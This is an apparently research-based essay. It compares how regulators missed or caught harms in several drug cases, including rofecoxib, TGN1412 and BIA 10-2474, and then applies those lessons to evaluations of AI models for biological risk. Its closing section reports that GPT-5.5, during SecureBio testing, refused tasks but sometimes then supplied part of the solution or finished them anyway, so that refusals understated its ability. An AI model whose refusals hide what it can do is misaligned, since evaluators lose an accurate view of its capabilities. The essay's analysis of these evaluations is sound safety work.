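The brochure on which both bodies relied contained mistranslations, reversed figures and other errors. The ANSM committee found the worst of them in the account of a pain test, in which researchers inject an irritant into a mouse's paw and score how much the mouse licks it. BIA 10-2474 cut the score by 29%, 28% and 41% at three increasing doses. Gabapentin, which doctors already prescribe for nerve pain, cut it by 76%. The brochure's chart of these results had the wrong label on the vertical axis and omitted the column for gabapentin.

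The missing column would have shown how modest the likely benefit was, though it would not have warned anyone about brain damage. The size of the benefit matters when healthy people are to take a risk for the sake of future patients. Of the 63 pages on laboratory and animal work, fewer than two dealt with the evidence that the drug relieved pain. In the mouse test, a tenfold increase in dose had barely increased the effect, which suggested that the smallest dose already blocked most of the FAAH. Bial never followed this up by testing enough lower doses to find out how much of the drug was needed.

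Outsiders could not check the brochure after the accident either. ANSM published the trial protocol on 22 January 2016, a day after *Le Figaro* did, but Bial refused to let the agency release the brochure or the file on the drug's manufacture, calling them industrial secrets. French law gave the company the right to object, according to the medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*.

### The neurological warning

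In April 2016 *Le Figaro* reported on a confidential ANSM document dated 18 January, eight days after the first man fell ill. *Le Quotidien du Médecin* summarised its contents. The assessor who reviewed the animal data had warned of an effect on the central nervous system, because of damage seen in dogs, mice, rats and monkeys. The clinical assessment left out this warning and stated that the drug was not a high-risk product and that the trial properly ensured safety.

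ANSM said the document was an interim administrative report and declined to confirm or comment on the newspaper's account. Later that year the news site Mediapart accused the agency of rewriting the report in milder terms before passing it to the social affairs inspectorate. Le Quotidien du Médecin (2016) reported that ANSM "categorically" denied hiding any information or document from the inspectorate or the courts. D'Autume and Duhamel list among their sources an internal ANSM review dated 27 January, nine days after the leaked document. The dates show that there was more than one version, but not that anyone removed the warning to mislead the inspectors.

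In its defence, ANSM cited the expert committee, which had found nothing in the animal data that ruled out giving the drug to people. The committee reported that two mice and one rat on very high doses had inflammation and scarring in the brain, especially in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Some monkeys on 100 mg/kg a day had damaged nerve fibres in the lower brainstem, but monkeys on lower doses did not. Bial sent photographs of the tissue at the committee's request, and the experts agreed that the findings had not been alarming at the time.

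They also warned about hindsight. Researchers give animals very large doses to provoke harm, then examine about 40 organs in each. After any accident, someone who searches the results from four species will probably find similar damage. Rodents in such studies often have lesions like those found in the three animals, which had shown no abnormal behaviour. Those lesions look significant now because the Rennes volunteers also had damage in the hippocampus.

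The committee's own report contains reasons for less confidence. The committee had seen no mention of such brain damage in studies of other FAAH inhibitors, and it judged that animals tolerated BIA 10-2474 clearly less well than those drugs. Several monkeys had to be put down at the highest doses, and dogs lost coordination. The safety margins were also thinner when measured by drug levels in the blood than when measured by dose. Where Bial could supply figures, monkeys had been exposed to about six times as much of the drug as people, and the other animals to about the same amount as people.

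The inspectorate's verdict adds less independent support than it seems to. D'Autume and Duhamel declined to fault the authorisation, but on the animal data they relied mainly on the same committee's opinion. That committee had no mandate to judge the authorisation because, the inspectors explained, some of its members worked regularly with ANSM. The inspectors asked for a panel of independent international experts to reassess how risky the drug should have seemed.

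The committee addressed whether the evidence justified banning the trial, but the leaked document raised the question of whether doctors should have run it differently. Evidence too weak to justify a ban can still justify such changes. If the clinical assessor had taken up the warning, ANSM could have asked for regular tests of memory and thinking, smaller dose increases, or a rule to stop after one neurological event. Trials of some other FAAH inhibitors included memory and thinking tests, but the Rennes protocol had only a brief questionnaire about cannabis-like effects at the start.

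Volunteers also reported symptoms to investigate with those tests. Two people on 10 mg a day had episodes of blurred vision. According to the leaked document, one person on 10 mg had a headache lasting 29 hours, and another on 20 mg had one lasting 49 hours. The companies saw no reason to stop, since headaches are common in early trials and nobody on 20 mg reported blurred vision. D'Autume and Duhamel agreed that the trial didn't need to stop, but thought the symptoms should have led the doctors to monitor the next group's nervous systems more closely.

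### What damaged the volunteers' brains

The expert committee considered the drug clearly responsible. All five sick volunteers had taken it, and neither person on placebo fell ill. Brain scans of four of the sick volunteers showed the same unusual damage on both sides, in the hippocampus and the pons, a part of the brainstem. The capsules contained the pure drug.

A shared genetic weakness was a poor explanation for the harm. About 38% of people carry two forms of FAAH, so the chance that all six treated volunteers did was 0.38⁶, or 3 in 1,000. The committee also ruled out an excess of anandamide. FAAH was already almost completely blocked at 5 mg, yet people had taken 20 mg a day for ten days without similar harm, and drugs that block FAAH more precisely had not caused it either.

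The remaining possibility was that the drug had acted on something other than FAAH. The committee's two leading hypotheses were that BIA 10-2474 had blocked other serine hydrolases in the brain, or that a fragment of the molecule, released when the drug bound to its target, had attached to brain proteins. If the drug slowly accumulated in the brain, either hypothesis could explain why 50 mg a day caused harm when a single dose of 100 mg had not, but not why the animals had avoided the same harm.

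In 2017 Annelot van Esbroeck and colleagues tested the first hypothesis in *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, published in *Science*. They used chemical probes that attach to working enzymes in human cells and tissue, but not to enzymes the drug has blocked. BIA 10-2474 blocked several fat-processing enzymes that Pfizer's compound did not. It also substantially changed the mix of fats in lab-grown human nerve cells, while Pfizer's compound did not. This was the kind of broad screen that the committee thought Bial should have done, and it confirmed that the drug was much less selective than its rival. It did not show that blocking these enzymes caused the injuries, because changes in cultured cells don't establish what caused bleeding in the brainstem.

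Huang and colleagues later found, in *Global portrait of protein targets of metabolites of the neurotoxic compound BIA 10-2474* (2019), that some of the drug's breakdown products bind to aldehyde dehydrogenases, a separate family of enzymes, one of which helps protect the brain from chemical damage. The expert committee had thought the breakdown products were unlikely to have caused the harm because so little of them circulated in the blood. A product that binds permanently could have an effect even in small amounts, but this study, too, identified only a possible mechanism and did not establish the cause.

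A second panel looked for milder injuries among the 84 other people who had taken the drug, 79 of whom had brain scans. ANSM's *CSST « examen des données cliniques et d'imagerie cérébrale des volontaires sains »* reports no damage like that seen in the 50 mg group. One man who had taken 10 mg a day, and had twice reported blurred vision, had damage left by a small stroke. The stroke could have happened during the trial, but the panel considered a link with the drug very unlikely, because the damage looked different from that in the 50 mg group and a stroke in that part of the brain does not cause blurred vision.

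In 2016 the Paris prosecutor, François Molins, announced that the man who died had had a hidden disease of the blood vessels in the brain long before the trial, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Molins thought the disease could explain the death, but it cannot explain why four other people fell ill at the same dose in the same week. At most, it may explain why the man's injury was fatal rather than serious.

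Molins opened a judicial investigation for involuntary manslaughter and involuntary injury, naming no suspect. Opening such an investigation does not establish criminal fault. The investigating judges were to decide whether criminal faults had certainly contributed to the harm, or whether it was a scientific accident. Molins said there did not seem to have been any warning of the harm in the animal tests. Biotrial's director said he was not sure there was any criminal fault.

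### The 2017 European guideline

The 2007 guideline gave sponsors little advice on how to raise the dose, beyond proceeding with caution. The expert committee complained of a "supremacy of rules over common sense" and asked for changes across Europe. Without waiting for those changes, ANSM drew up its own plan to make first-in-human trials in healthy volunteers safer, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

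The European Medicines Agency adopted a revised guideline in July 2017 that took effect in February 2018. It covers trials that combine single and repeated doses in one protocol, as the Rennes trial did. Sponsors should justify the highest dose as well as the first, and consider the point at which the drug saturates its target. In healthy volunteers, they should normally stay within the range of doses expected to have a useful effect. They should review the results from earlier groups before starting the next, and use sentinel dosing in the repeated-dose part too unless they can justify omitting it. They should stop dosing after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

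Under the guideline's rule on saturation, Bial would have had to justify every dose much above 5 mg at Rennes. The stopping rule would have prevented the sixth dose, because Biotrial had raised a possible link with the drug the night before. But the guideline is still advice, not law, and sponsors can depart from most of it if they give reasons. It therefore works only if an assessor reads those reasons critically and has time to object.

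### France's 14-day fast track

France is shortening that time for some early trials under a pilot scheme that opened on 16 March 2026. ANSM's *Dispositif d'évaluation accélérée des essais cliniques en France (fast-track)* (2026) sets a limit of 14 days for a decision if neither the agency nor the ethics committee has questions, and 49 days if either does. The ordinary limits are 31 and 106 days. These periods exclude the initial check that the application is complete.

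The scheme appears to cover first-in-human trials, although its rules do not mention them by name. ANSM's *Essais cliniques* (2026) limits it to early-phase trials that take place only in France and meet at least one of three conditions: the trial concerns a serious, rare or disabling disease without a suitable treatment, the drug works in an entirely new way, or an adult trial will include adolescents. A drug that works in an entirely new way has often never been given to humans. The scheme does not exclude healthy volunteers either, since ANSM's *Formulaire d'éligibilité Fast-Track* (2026) includes a question on whether the trial will involve them. An earlier fast track excluded them, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ANSM accélère l'autorisation des études cliniques*.

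BIA 10-2474 might not have qualified, because other companies had already tested FAAH inhibitors and doctors had other drugs for nerve pain. TGN1412, the first drug of its kind, would have met the condition on new mechanisms if its sponsor had tested it only in France. The scheme therefore offers its fastest review to some of the drugs that assessors know least about. ANSM acknowledges that the applications it prioritizes may be the most complex. It has set up a committee to follow the selected trials closely and can refuse fast-track review if it lacks the staff.

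ANSM (2025) presented the scheme as a way to attract trials to France amid strong international competition and to give patients earlier access to new treatments. Those are real benefits, and a short review is not necessarily careless. In 2015 ANSM had 57 days and still did not ask about dose escalation. In ANSM's annual report for 2025, its director of authorisations, Gaëlle Guyader, describes the agency as both a regulator and a facilitator, with patients' safety as the priority. The timetable makes it somewhat harder to combine these roles, because an assessor who asks a sponsor to justify its highest dose can turn a 14-day approval into one that takes up to 49 days.

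## What the four cases share and where they differ

In all four cases, somebody raised a relevant doubt before the harm was clear. No regulator had complete data and simply failed to notice a harm. Rofecoxib after March 2000 comes closest, because the FDA had the VIGOR results, but its staff noticed the heart attacks and doubted Merck's explanation. In the other cases, the evidence was missing, thin or contradictory.

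| | Rofecoxib | Rosiglitazone | TGN1412 | BIA 10-2474 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the file | In 1999, short trials without an excess of heart attacks; from 2000, VIGOR's 20 against 4 | Lower blood sugar and signs of fluid retention; from 2005, pooled trials with more heart problems | Healthy monkeys, quiet cell tests, and a brochure that named cytokine release | Brain lesions in a few animals on very high doses; tests on three related enzymes |
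| Absent | A long placebo trial; Merck's own analysis of the Alzheimer's deaths | A sound trial of heart attacks | A test that reacted as the human body does; an occupancy calculation | A broad screen for other targets; blood results from the 20 mg group |
| Who noticed | FDA reviewers, a Merck statistician, outside cardiologists | European reviewers, GSK, FDA staff, outside analysts | The assessor of the animal work, in part; the sponsor, which thought the risk low | The assessor of the animal data, according to a leaked document |
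| Why the decision did not change | Naproxen offered another explanation, and a new label needed Merck's consent | Studies conflicted, and regulators waited for RECORD | The monkeys had stayed well, and nobody asked about the interval between volunteers | The clinical assessment left out the warning, and the plan met the rules |
| What exposed the harm | A placebo trial in people with bowel polyps | An outside meta-analysis exposed a possible risk, still disputed | Six men fell ill within hours | Volunteers fell ill from the fifth day of dosing |

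The two marketed drugs and the two trial drugs failed in different ways. With the marketed drugs, the concern was heart attacks, which are common in older people and diabetics, so nobody can tell whether a pill caused a particular one. Only a comparison between groups can reveal an excess, and people can dispute the methods for years while patients keep taking the drug. In the London and Rennes trials, the harm was clear without statistics, because healthy young men do not spontaneously develop organ failure together. The mistakes in those cases were made beforehand, in the tests and the trial plan.

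### Errors in the analysis

Rosiglitazone is the clearest example of relying on a stand-in measure. Regulators approved it because it lowered blood sugar, which was little help in judging the risk of heart attacks. This criticism holds even if the drug turns out to be harmless to arteries, because regulators would still have approved it without knowing that. TeGenero made a related mistake with TGN1412 when it assumed that the drug would have similar effects in monkeys and humans because it bound similarly in both.

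The best explanation for the FDA's decision on rofecoxib in 1999 is that the trials had recorded too few events to show the risk. This is strongly supported, because even when the Berne team later pooled the trials before VIGOR, they found no excess. Small numbers mattered much less for TGN1412. All six men who received it fell ill, so giving it to one man would have been enough to reveal the danger.

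The error with the strongest evidence is the use of a test system that could not show the drug's harm to humans. NIBSC in effect tested for this error when it got reassuring results from TeGenero's tests and a violent reaction from its own. The animals given BIA 10-2474 may also have been unable to show the harm, but this is a guess because nobody knows how the drug damaged the volunteers' brains.

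Merck's choices about which patients and events to count greatly affected the rofecoxib figures. Its internal analysis of the Alzheimer's trials in April 2001 gave a death rate three times as high on the drug, while the counts it sent the FDA in July gave a ratio of 1.72. But these trials are weaker evidence against on-treatment analysis itself, because by the end both methods gave a ratio just above 2. Merck benefited instead from choosing a different time window for each trial.

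Failure to pool the evidence was only part of the problem. Merck pooled its rofecoxib trials, but used a combined count that diluted the excess of heart attacks. GSK pooled its rosiglitazone trials, but American doctors heard nothing until 19 months after the FDA received the first result. Pooling makes a risk detectable earlier, but somebody still has to act on it.

Only the BIA 10-2474 trial provides evidence of the last error, raising a dose on old data, and that evidence is moderate. The missing results from the 20 mg group might not have changed the next dose, and nobody knows whether a smaller increase would have been safe.

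### Errors in the institutions

*Le Figaro*'s leaked document is the best-known evidence of a warning lost between teams, but ANSM never confirmed the newspaper's account. The MHRA's reports on TGN1412 are more reliable evidence because the agency released them itself. One assessor noticed that the antibody behaved oddly in monkeys, while the medical assessor did not ask about cytokine release or the interval between doses. Doubts that arose later were also hard to act on. The Royal Statistical Society reports that ethics committees received new legal advice in March 2006 that they could not suspend their approval of a drug trial and could only write to the head of the MHRA's trials unit.

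The rules for British ethics committees called for statistical expertise, but the committees were told to rely on the MHRA for safety, and the MHRA had no duty to assess a trial's statistics. The committee that reviewed TGN1412 had no statistician, though some members designed and analysed studies in their own work. The case is only moderate evidence that missing expertise was to blame, since the statisticians who later criticised the ten-minute interval already knew what had happened.

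The TGN1412 and Rennes trials both strongly support the charge that people mistook compliance for safety. Before any formal review, the opinion inside the MHRA was that the TGN1412 trial's design was fairly typical, and the Royal Statistical Society's sample of other trials supported this. But those other trials had mostly tested familiar kinds of drugs. The Rennes trial's plan also met the rules, even though its conditions for stopping were lax.

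Slow action on an already approved product is well documented for rofecoxib, whose label took two years to change, and for rosiglitazone. In 2007 Congress passed a law giving the FDA stronger powers. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), compared drugs approved before and after the law took effect. Among drugs that drew a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Over the whole follow-up, however, they found no statistically significant difference in the time to a first action. The researchers think the power to order label changes could explain the quicker actions, but they warn that the study was not designed to establish causes, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

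The last institutional error is keeping files that nobody can compare. *How to Interpret an Investigator's Brochure for Meaningful Risk Assessment* sets out a recommended table of contents for the brochure, but the numbers inside may still be useless for comparison. European regulators published two mock applications to show sponsors what to submit. The Royal Statistical Society found that one gave the largest non-lethal dose as 800 mg/kg in mice and 850 mg/kg in rats without stating how many animals had received it. The same document included the instruction "Extensive information on study design not needed". The MHRA's database did not mark which trials were first-in-human until June 2006. These faults probably did not cause the TGN1412 disaster, because the drug had few predecessors to compare it with, but they left everyone unable to say, in the week after it, how dangerous such trials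 usually were.

### Would outsiders with the same file have caught the harm?

Outsiders would almost certainly not have detected rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk in 1999, because they would have had too few events to work with, as the FDA did. After VIGOR, outsiders did detect it, using documents from the FDA's website. They learned little that FDA staff did not know, but they could publish without first agreeing the wording with Merck. For the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, an outsider with the FDA's file in July 2001 would have seen the FDA's milder counts but not the threefold ratio, which only Merck had. In that case, secrecy between Merck and the FDA did more damage than secrecy between the FDA and the public.

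Nissen and Wolski found the rosiglitazone signal in posted trial summaries, which contained less data than the FDA had. Their work shows that outside readers can bring a signal into the open, but not that they can settle the question, which later researchers with individual patient records could not do. Thomas Marciniak, who worked inside the FDA, found the cases that RECORD's expert panel had never received. An outsider with only the trial's summary tables would have had no reason to suspect that any were missing.

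No reader of the TGN1412 file could have found the cytokine storm in it, because the tests had not produced one. The official expert group's final report came nine months after the trial, and *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, an article from the news service Science|Business, called the recreation of the effect in a laboratory the report's crucial element. A careful outsider could still have done the occupancy calculation and objected to dosing six men within an hour, without predicting anything about cytokines.

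An outside reader helps only if somebody asks the right question and the reader is independent of the sponsor. The ethics committee consulted immunologists and still did not question the interval.

For BIA 10-2474, the answer is mixed. Outsiders could have seen that Bial had tested few related enzymes, and could have asked why the top dose was so high. Academic chemists did run the broader enzyme screen in 2017, after the drug had become notorious. But outsiders would probably not have predicted brain damage, since the experts who examined the animal lesions after the death still did not find them alarming. The more telling evidence, the long headaches and the slow build-up of the drug in the blood, appeared during the trial, so access to the application would not have revealed it. Someone independent would have had to follow the results as they came in.

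Outside access was therefore most clearly useful where the data already contained enough events and the obstacle was reluctance to publish or act. It would have helped least with TGN1412, where a new experiment was needed.

### How often approved drugs later need safety action

Four disasters can't show how often confidential review fails, because drugs that turn out well don't get long reports. In the newest count for marketed drugs, Doernberg and colleagues found that of 560 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23.2%) later had at least one serious safety action, over a median follow-up of 12.1 years. They counted withdrawals for safety, new boxed warnings and official safety communications. Boxed warnings affected 14.5% of the drugs and safety communications 13.8%, according to AJMC, with some drugs getting both. Only 1.4%, or about eight drugs, were withdrawn for safety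 reasons.

Withdrawals were somewhat more common over a longer period. *How Safe Are New Drugs?* (2023) found that 39 of the drugs the FDA approved between 1980 and 2021, or 3.0%, were withdrawn for safety reasons. Rofecoxib is one of them, so it is an extreme case even among drugs with safety problems.

The wider rate depends heavily on what the researchers count:

- An earlier study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 used similar categories and found that 32% were affected, as Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported.
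- *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* gives 69%, or 36 of 52 cancer drugs. These had reached the market on early evidence, and the study also counted ordinary new warnings on the label. Only two were withdrawn for safety.
- In Europe, *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found a safety communication or withdrawal for 53 of 185 new medicines (28.6%). The French regulator had issued at least one communication for 50 of the medicines and the Spanish regulator for only 21.

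The French and Spanish regulators were monitoring the same medicines, so a count of safety actions reflects how regulators behave as well as how safe the drugs are.

A safety action also doesn't always mean that the original review failed. Pre-approval trials are too small to detect rare harms, and a warning added two years later may mean that monitoring worked. In the study by Doernberg and colleagues, drugs whose review lasted more than 400 days had their first safety action sooner than others. This is probably because reviewers spend longer on drugs that already look troublesome, and it isn't evidence that slow review makes drugs dangerous. None of these studies measures how often the evidence of harm was already in the file at approval, which would be the most useful thing to know.

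### How often early trials injure volunteers

Serious injury is rare in phase 1 trials, the early stage that includes first-in-human trials. Three sets of figures, mostly or entirely from healthy volunteers, agree roughly on the rate:

| Where and when | Participants | Serious events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1992 to 2000 | 81,471 | 171 | 0.21% |
| Pfizer's three units, 2004 to 2011 | 11,028 | 34 | 0.31% |
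| One unit in Leeds, 2016 to 2021 | 3,194 | 15 | 0.47% |

The British figures come from a voluntary industry body, and the Royal Statistical Society, which included them in its report, complained that they did not separate drug from placebo. The Pfizer study is more informative. Penn Today reports that the experimental drug caused 11 of the study's 34 serious events, about one for every 1,000 participants, and that study procedures caused seven more. Nobody died or suffered lasting disability from a drug. By the rule of three, though, the risk of death could still be as high as about one in 3,700 when none of 11,028 participants died. The figures also come from one large company's own units. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* reports that, in the Leeds data, first-in-human trials had fewer adverse events of all kinds than other early trials. Low starting doses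 may be the reason.

Regulators approve or refuse whole trials, and the injuries in London and Rennes came in clusters, so an average risk per volunteer is not quite what a regulator needs. The Royal Statistical Society tried to convert the 171 British events into a rate per trial. It assumed that they had occurred in about 150 trials, out of a total of between 2,000 and 8,000, which gave a risk of 1.9% to 7.6% per trial. *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025), a statement for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, later quoted this range as the rate of serious events in phase 1 trials in the 1990s. The range is a rough guess at the risk per trial, and would be about ten to forty times too high if read as the risk per volunteer.

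The best direct evidence is a set of 87 first-in-human trials whose designs the MHRA released after an appeal. Of the 49 in healthy volunteers, only the TGN1412 trial had a suspected serious reaction, a rate of 2% (95% confidence interval from under 0.1% to about 11%). But 32 of the 49 tested ordinary chemical drugs. Among the 17 that tested biological products such as antibodies, the rate was 6%, and the upper end of the interval was about 29%. After the TGN1412 disaster in London, experts reassured the public by citing a safety record that was accurate but came mostly from chemical drugs, so people could learn rather little from it about the risk of a new antibody.

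### A drug that the FDA kept off the market

Rimonabant, a weight-loss pill that blocks the brain receptor anandamide activates, shows the same kind of review working. The European Union approved it in 2006, but the FDA's advisers voted unanimously against approval in June 2007 because of safety concerns. MDedge's *Maker of Weight-Loss Drug Pulls Application* reports that neither the FDA nor its advisers doubted that the drug worked, with patients losing about 5% of their weight. But the FDA's analysis found depression and suicidal symptoms twice as often on rimonabant as on placebo, according to *Weight loss* in the French drug bulletin Prescrire. Some accounts say the FDA refused the drug after the vote, and others say the company withdrew its application first, but it never went on sale in the United States.

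Europe took longer to reach the same outcome. The European Medicines Agency records that European regulators told doctors in July 2007 not to give rimonabant to people who had major depression or were taking antidepressants, and in May 2008 asked for a further change to the product information about depression. By the time the agency recommended suspension, the drug was on sale in 18 member states. It lost its European approval in January 2009, according to *Seventeen years since rimonabant's downfall*.

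The FDA did several things here that it had not done, or could not do, with rofecoxib and rosiglitazone. It had placebo comparisons, analysed the specific harm, and weighed the result before millions of Americans were taking the pill. Refusing the drug also meant giving up only a modest benefit. Yet the case is poor evidence for secrecy, because the FDA's advisers met in public and, as Prescrire points out, published trials already showed psychiatric side effects when Europe approved the drug. Nor does the case justify ranking the FDA above European regulators, whose reviewers had been more cautious about rosiglitazone.

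There are surely more successes of this kind, but confidentiality hides most of them. RAPS describes a study in which FDA researchers compared the agency's refusal letters with what the companies told the public. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one company's press release mentioned this. Some of those differences may have been due to chance, but readers of the press releases could not have judged that. Regular publication of the letters would make successes easier to count. The FDA suspended publication in April 2026 after an anonymous drug company petitioned, according to the consulting firm RSM. The agency later resumed it, although Liu's report in November suggested another halt.

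### Hindsight and the cost of false alarms

Warning signs in a trial's file look clearer once people know how the trial ended. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* states that the drug's binding to memory T cells "should have been discovered" before anyone received it. That is partly fair, because scientists knew that CD28 sits on most T cells. But the finding that explained why the monkeys stayed healthy appeared only in 2010. Bonate and colleagues write that most experts now reject the official description of the harm as unpredictable. They may be right about the dose, but experts who already know the outcome are not neutral.

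A fairer way to judge a missed clue is to ask how many harmless trials also had it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 first-in-human trials, 10 are dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the dangerous trials and 20% of the harmless ones. The sign therefore appears in 8 dangerous trials and 198 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the trials with the sign are dangerous. Banning every trial with the sign would stop 198 harmless trials to prevent 8 dangerous ones. But the sign would be well worth acting on if the response were to wait a day between volunteers.

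By this test, the brain lesions in the BIA 10-2474 animals were a weak reason for a ban but a decent reason for closer monitoring. The ten-minute dosing interval in London was the least defensible decision, since lengthening it required no prediction and would have taken an afternoon or two.

Even small precautions add up when regulators apply them to every drug. Bonate and colleagues object to routine sentinel dosing for this reason, and because it can give false comfort. If a drug seriously harms one person in ten, giving it to a single sentinel has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, while giving it to six people has about an even chance. Bonate and colleagues overstate how rigid the European guideline is, since it lets sponsors justify departures. They would reserve sentinel dosing for drugs with particular risk factors, among them a new mechanism, low selectivity, a permanent bond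 with the target, and doubt about whether the test animals are relevant. TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 would each have met at least one of these conditions. But someone must first recognise the risk factors, and Bial had judged BIA 10-2474 not to be high-risk.

A false alarm about a marketed drug can deprive patients of a useful treatment. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, count 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. They attribute 88 removals to manufacturers and 78 to the FDA, but this split may be unreliable because they list rofecoxib among the drugs the FDA banned, although Merck withdrew it. One of the 88 was doxylamine, a widely used remedy for nausea in pregnancy, which its maker withdrew after lawsuits over suspected birth defects. The FDA approved doxylamine, combined with vitamin B6, for the same use again in 2013, after pregnant women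 in the United States had gone three decades without an approved product.

No one has worked out how many late safety problems a good system should have. Nicholas Downing, who led the study of 222 drugs, told Brennan that its data could not show whether regulators were finding the "right number". Caleb Alexander of Johns Hopkins University called it "the million-dollar question" in Scientific American. To reach a rate of zero, regulators would have to withhold useful drugs until trials had ruled out even very rare harms, and patients would fall ill or die waiting. The tolerable rate also depends on the drug. A cancer treatment can justify a risk to the heart more easily than a pill that reduces body weight by 5% can justify a risk of suicide.

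## How the analytic errors could recur in assessments of AI and biological risk

People who test AI models for biological risk can make the same analytic mistakes as the companies and regulators in the drug cases, and published assessments already contain versions of several of these mistakes. So far the assessments provide evidence of misleading measurements, but none shows that a developer released a dangerous model by mistake.

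### Benchmark scores and real ability

Assessments of AI and biological risk often use a model's score on a benchmark, or knowledge test, as a proxy for risk, much as reviews of rosiglitazone used blood sugar as a proxy for patients' health. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written by the research group Epoch AI in mid-2025, examined what eight developers had published. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no evidence of testing for biological risk.

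AI models soon outscored experts on most of these benchmarks. One of the hardest is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own field, while the leading model scored 43.8%. Epoch AI argues that a low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. The questions do not test manual skill or access to a laboratory. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

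The best evidence on what high scores mean in practice comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone on five laboratory tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive. Together, the tasks stood in for more dangerous work on viruses.

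Of these novices, 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates (the relative risk) was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the model users became less confident during the trial that the models were helping them.

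Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their ratios are not directly comparable. But they used many of the same models, so the contrast probably comes from the tasks and the participants.

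In a third study, two measures from the same experiment pointed to different conclusions. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model for Amazon. Their 527 participants wrote plans for misuse in four areas, including biology, and experts judged the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. In biology, the experts rated the instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of cases, well above the study's threshold of 10%. Yet the biological plans written with the model's help were not materially better than the others. The plans were also only a stand-in for actual misuse, since nobody carried them out.

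There is therefore direct evidence that benchmark scores have so far overstated how much models help novices in a laboratory, so a developer who treats a high score as a warning will err on the side of caution. It would be more dangerous to clear a model because novices failed with it, when someone with laboratory training might have succeeded. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial points out that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice attempting laboratory work. The post calls for pilot studies with experts, which will be harder to recruit for and to score.

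The trial was also a stand-in for a real attempt. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. But it ended the trial after eight weeks and forbade participants to study at home, limits a determined person would not face.

### Too few successes

The rofecoxib trials before approval had too few heart attacks to reveal a doubling of the risk. The Active Site trial had a similar weakness, since its main result rested on nine people who completed the core tasks. If two more people with AI models had finished, their group's completion rate would have been 1.18 times that of the group without AI models, instead of 0.79 times.

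The researchers had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Outside forecasters were less optimistic but still expected too many successes. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% and 27%.

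With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Reaching the usual 80% would have taken a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

More detailed measures suggest that the models did help somewhat. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. A statistical model combining the results of all the tasks estimated that AI assistance multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had not planned this analysis and added it because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main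 result.

This error has therefore occurred, though the researchers reported it openly. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

### Tests that could not show the ability

TeGenero's cell test gave a reassuring result because TGN1412 hardly activates blood cells suspended in liquid. An AI test can also be falsely reassuring if the model refuses to answer or lacks the tools it needs, or if the people using it lack skill.

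SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, encountered refusals when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the content filters that normally block some biological requests, but the model had also learned during training to refuse them. The model never refused on the Virology Capabilities Test and scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. On most of a set of nine tasks involving protein-design software, it refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining attempts.

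In some runs, the model refused to help but then supplied part of the solution or even completed the task. Counting every refusal as a failure would therefore have underestimated what the model could do.

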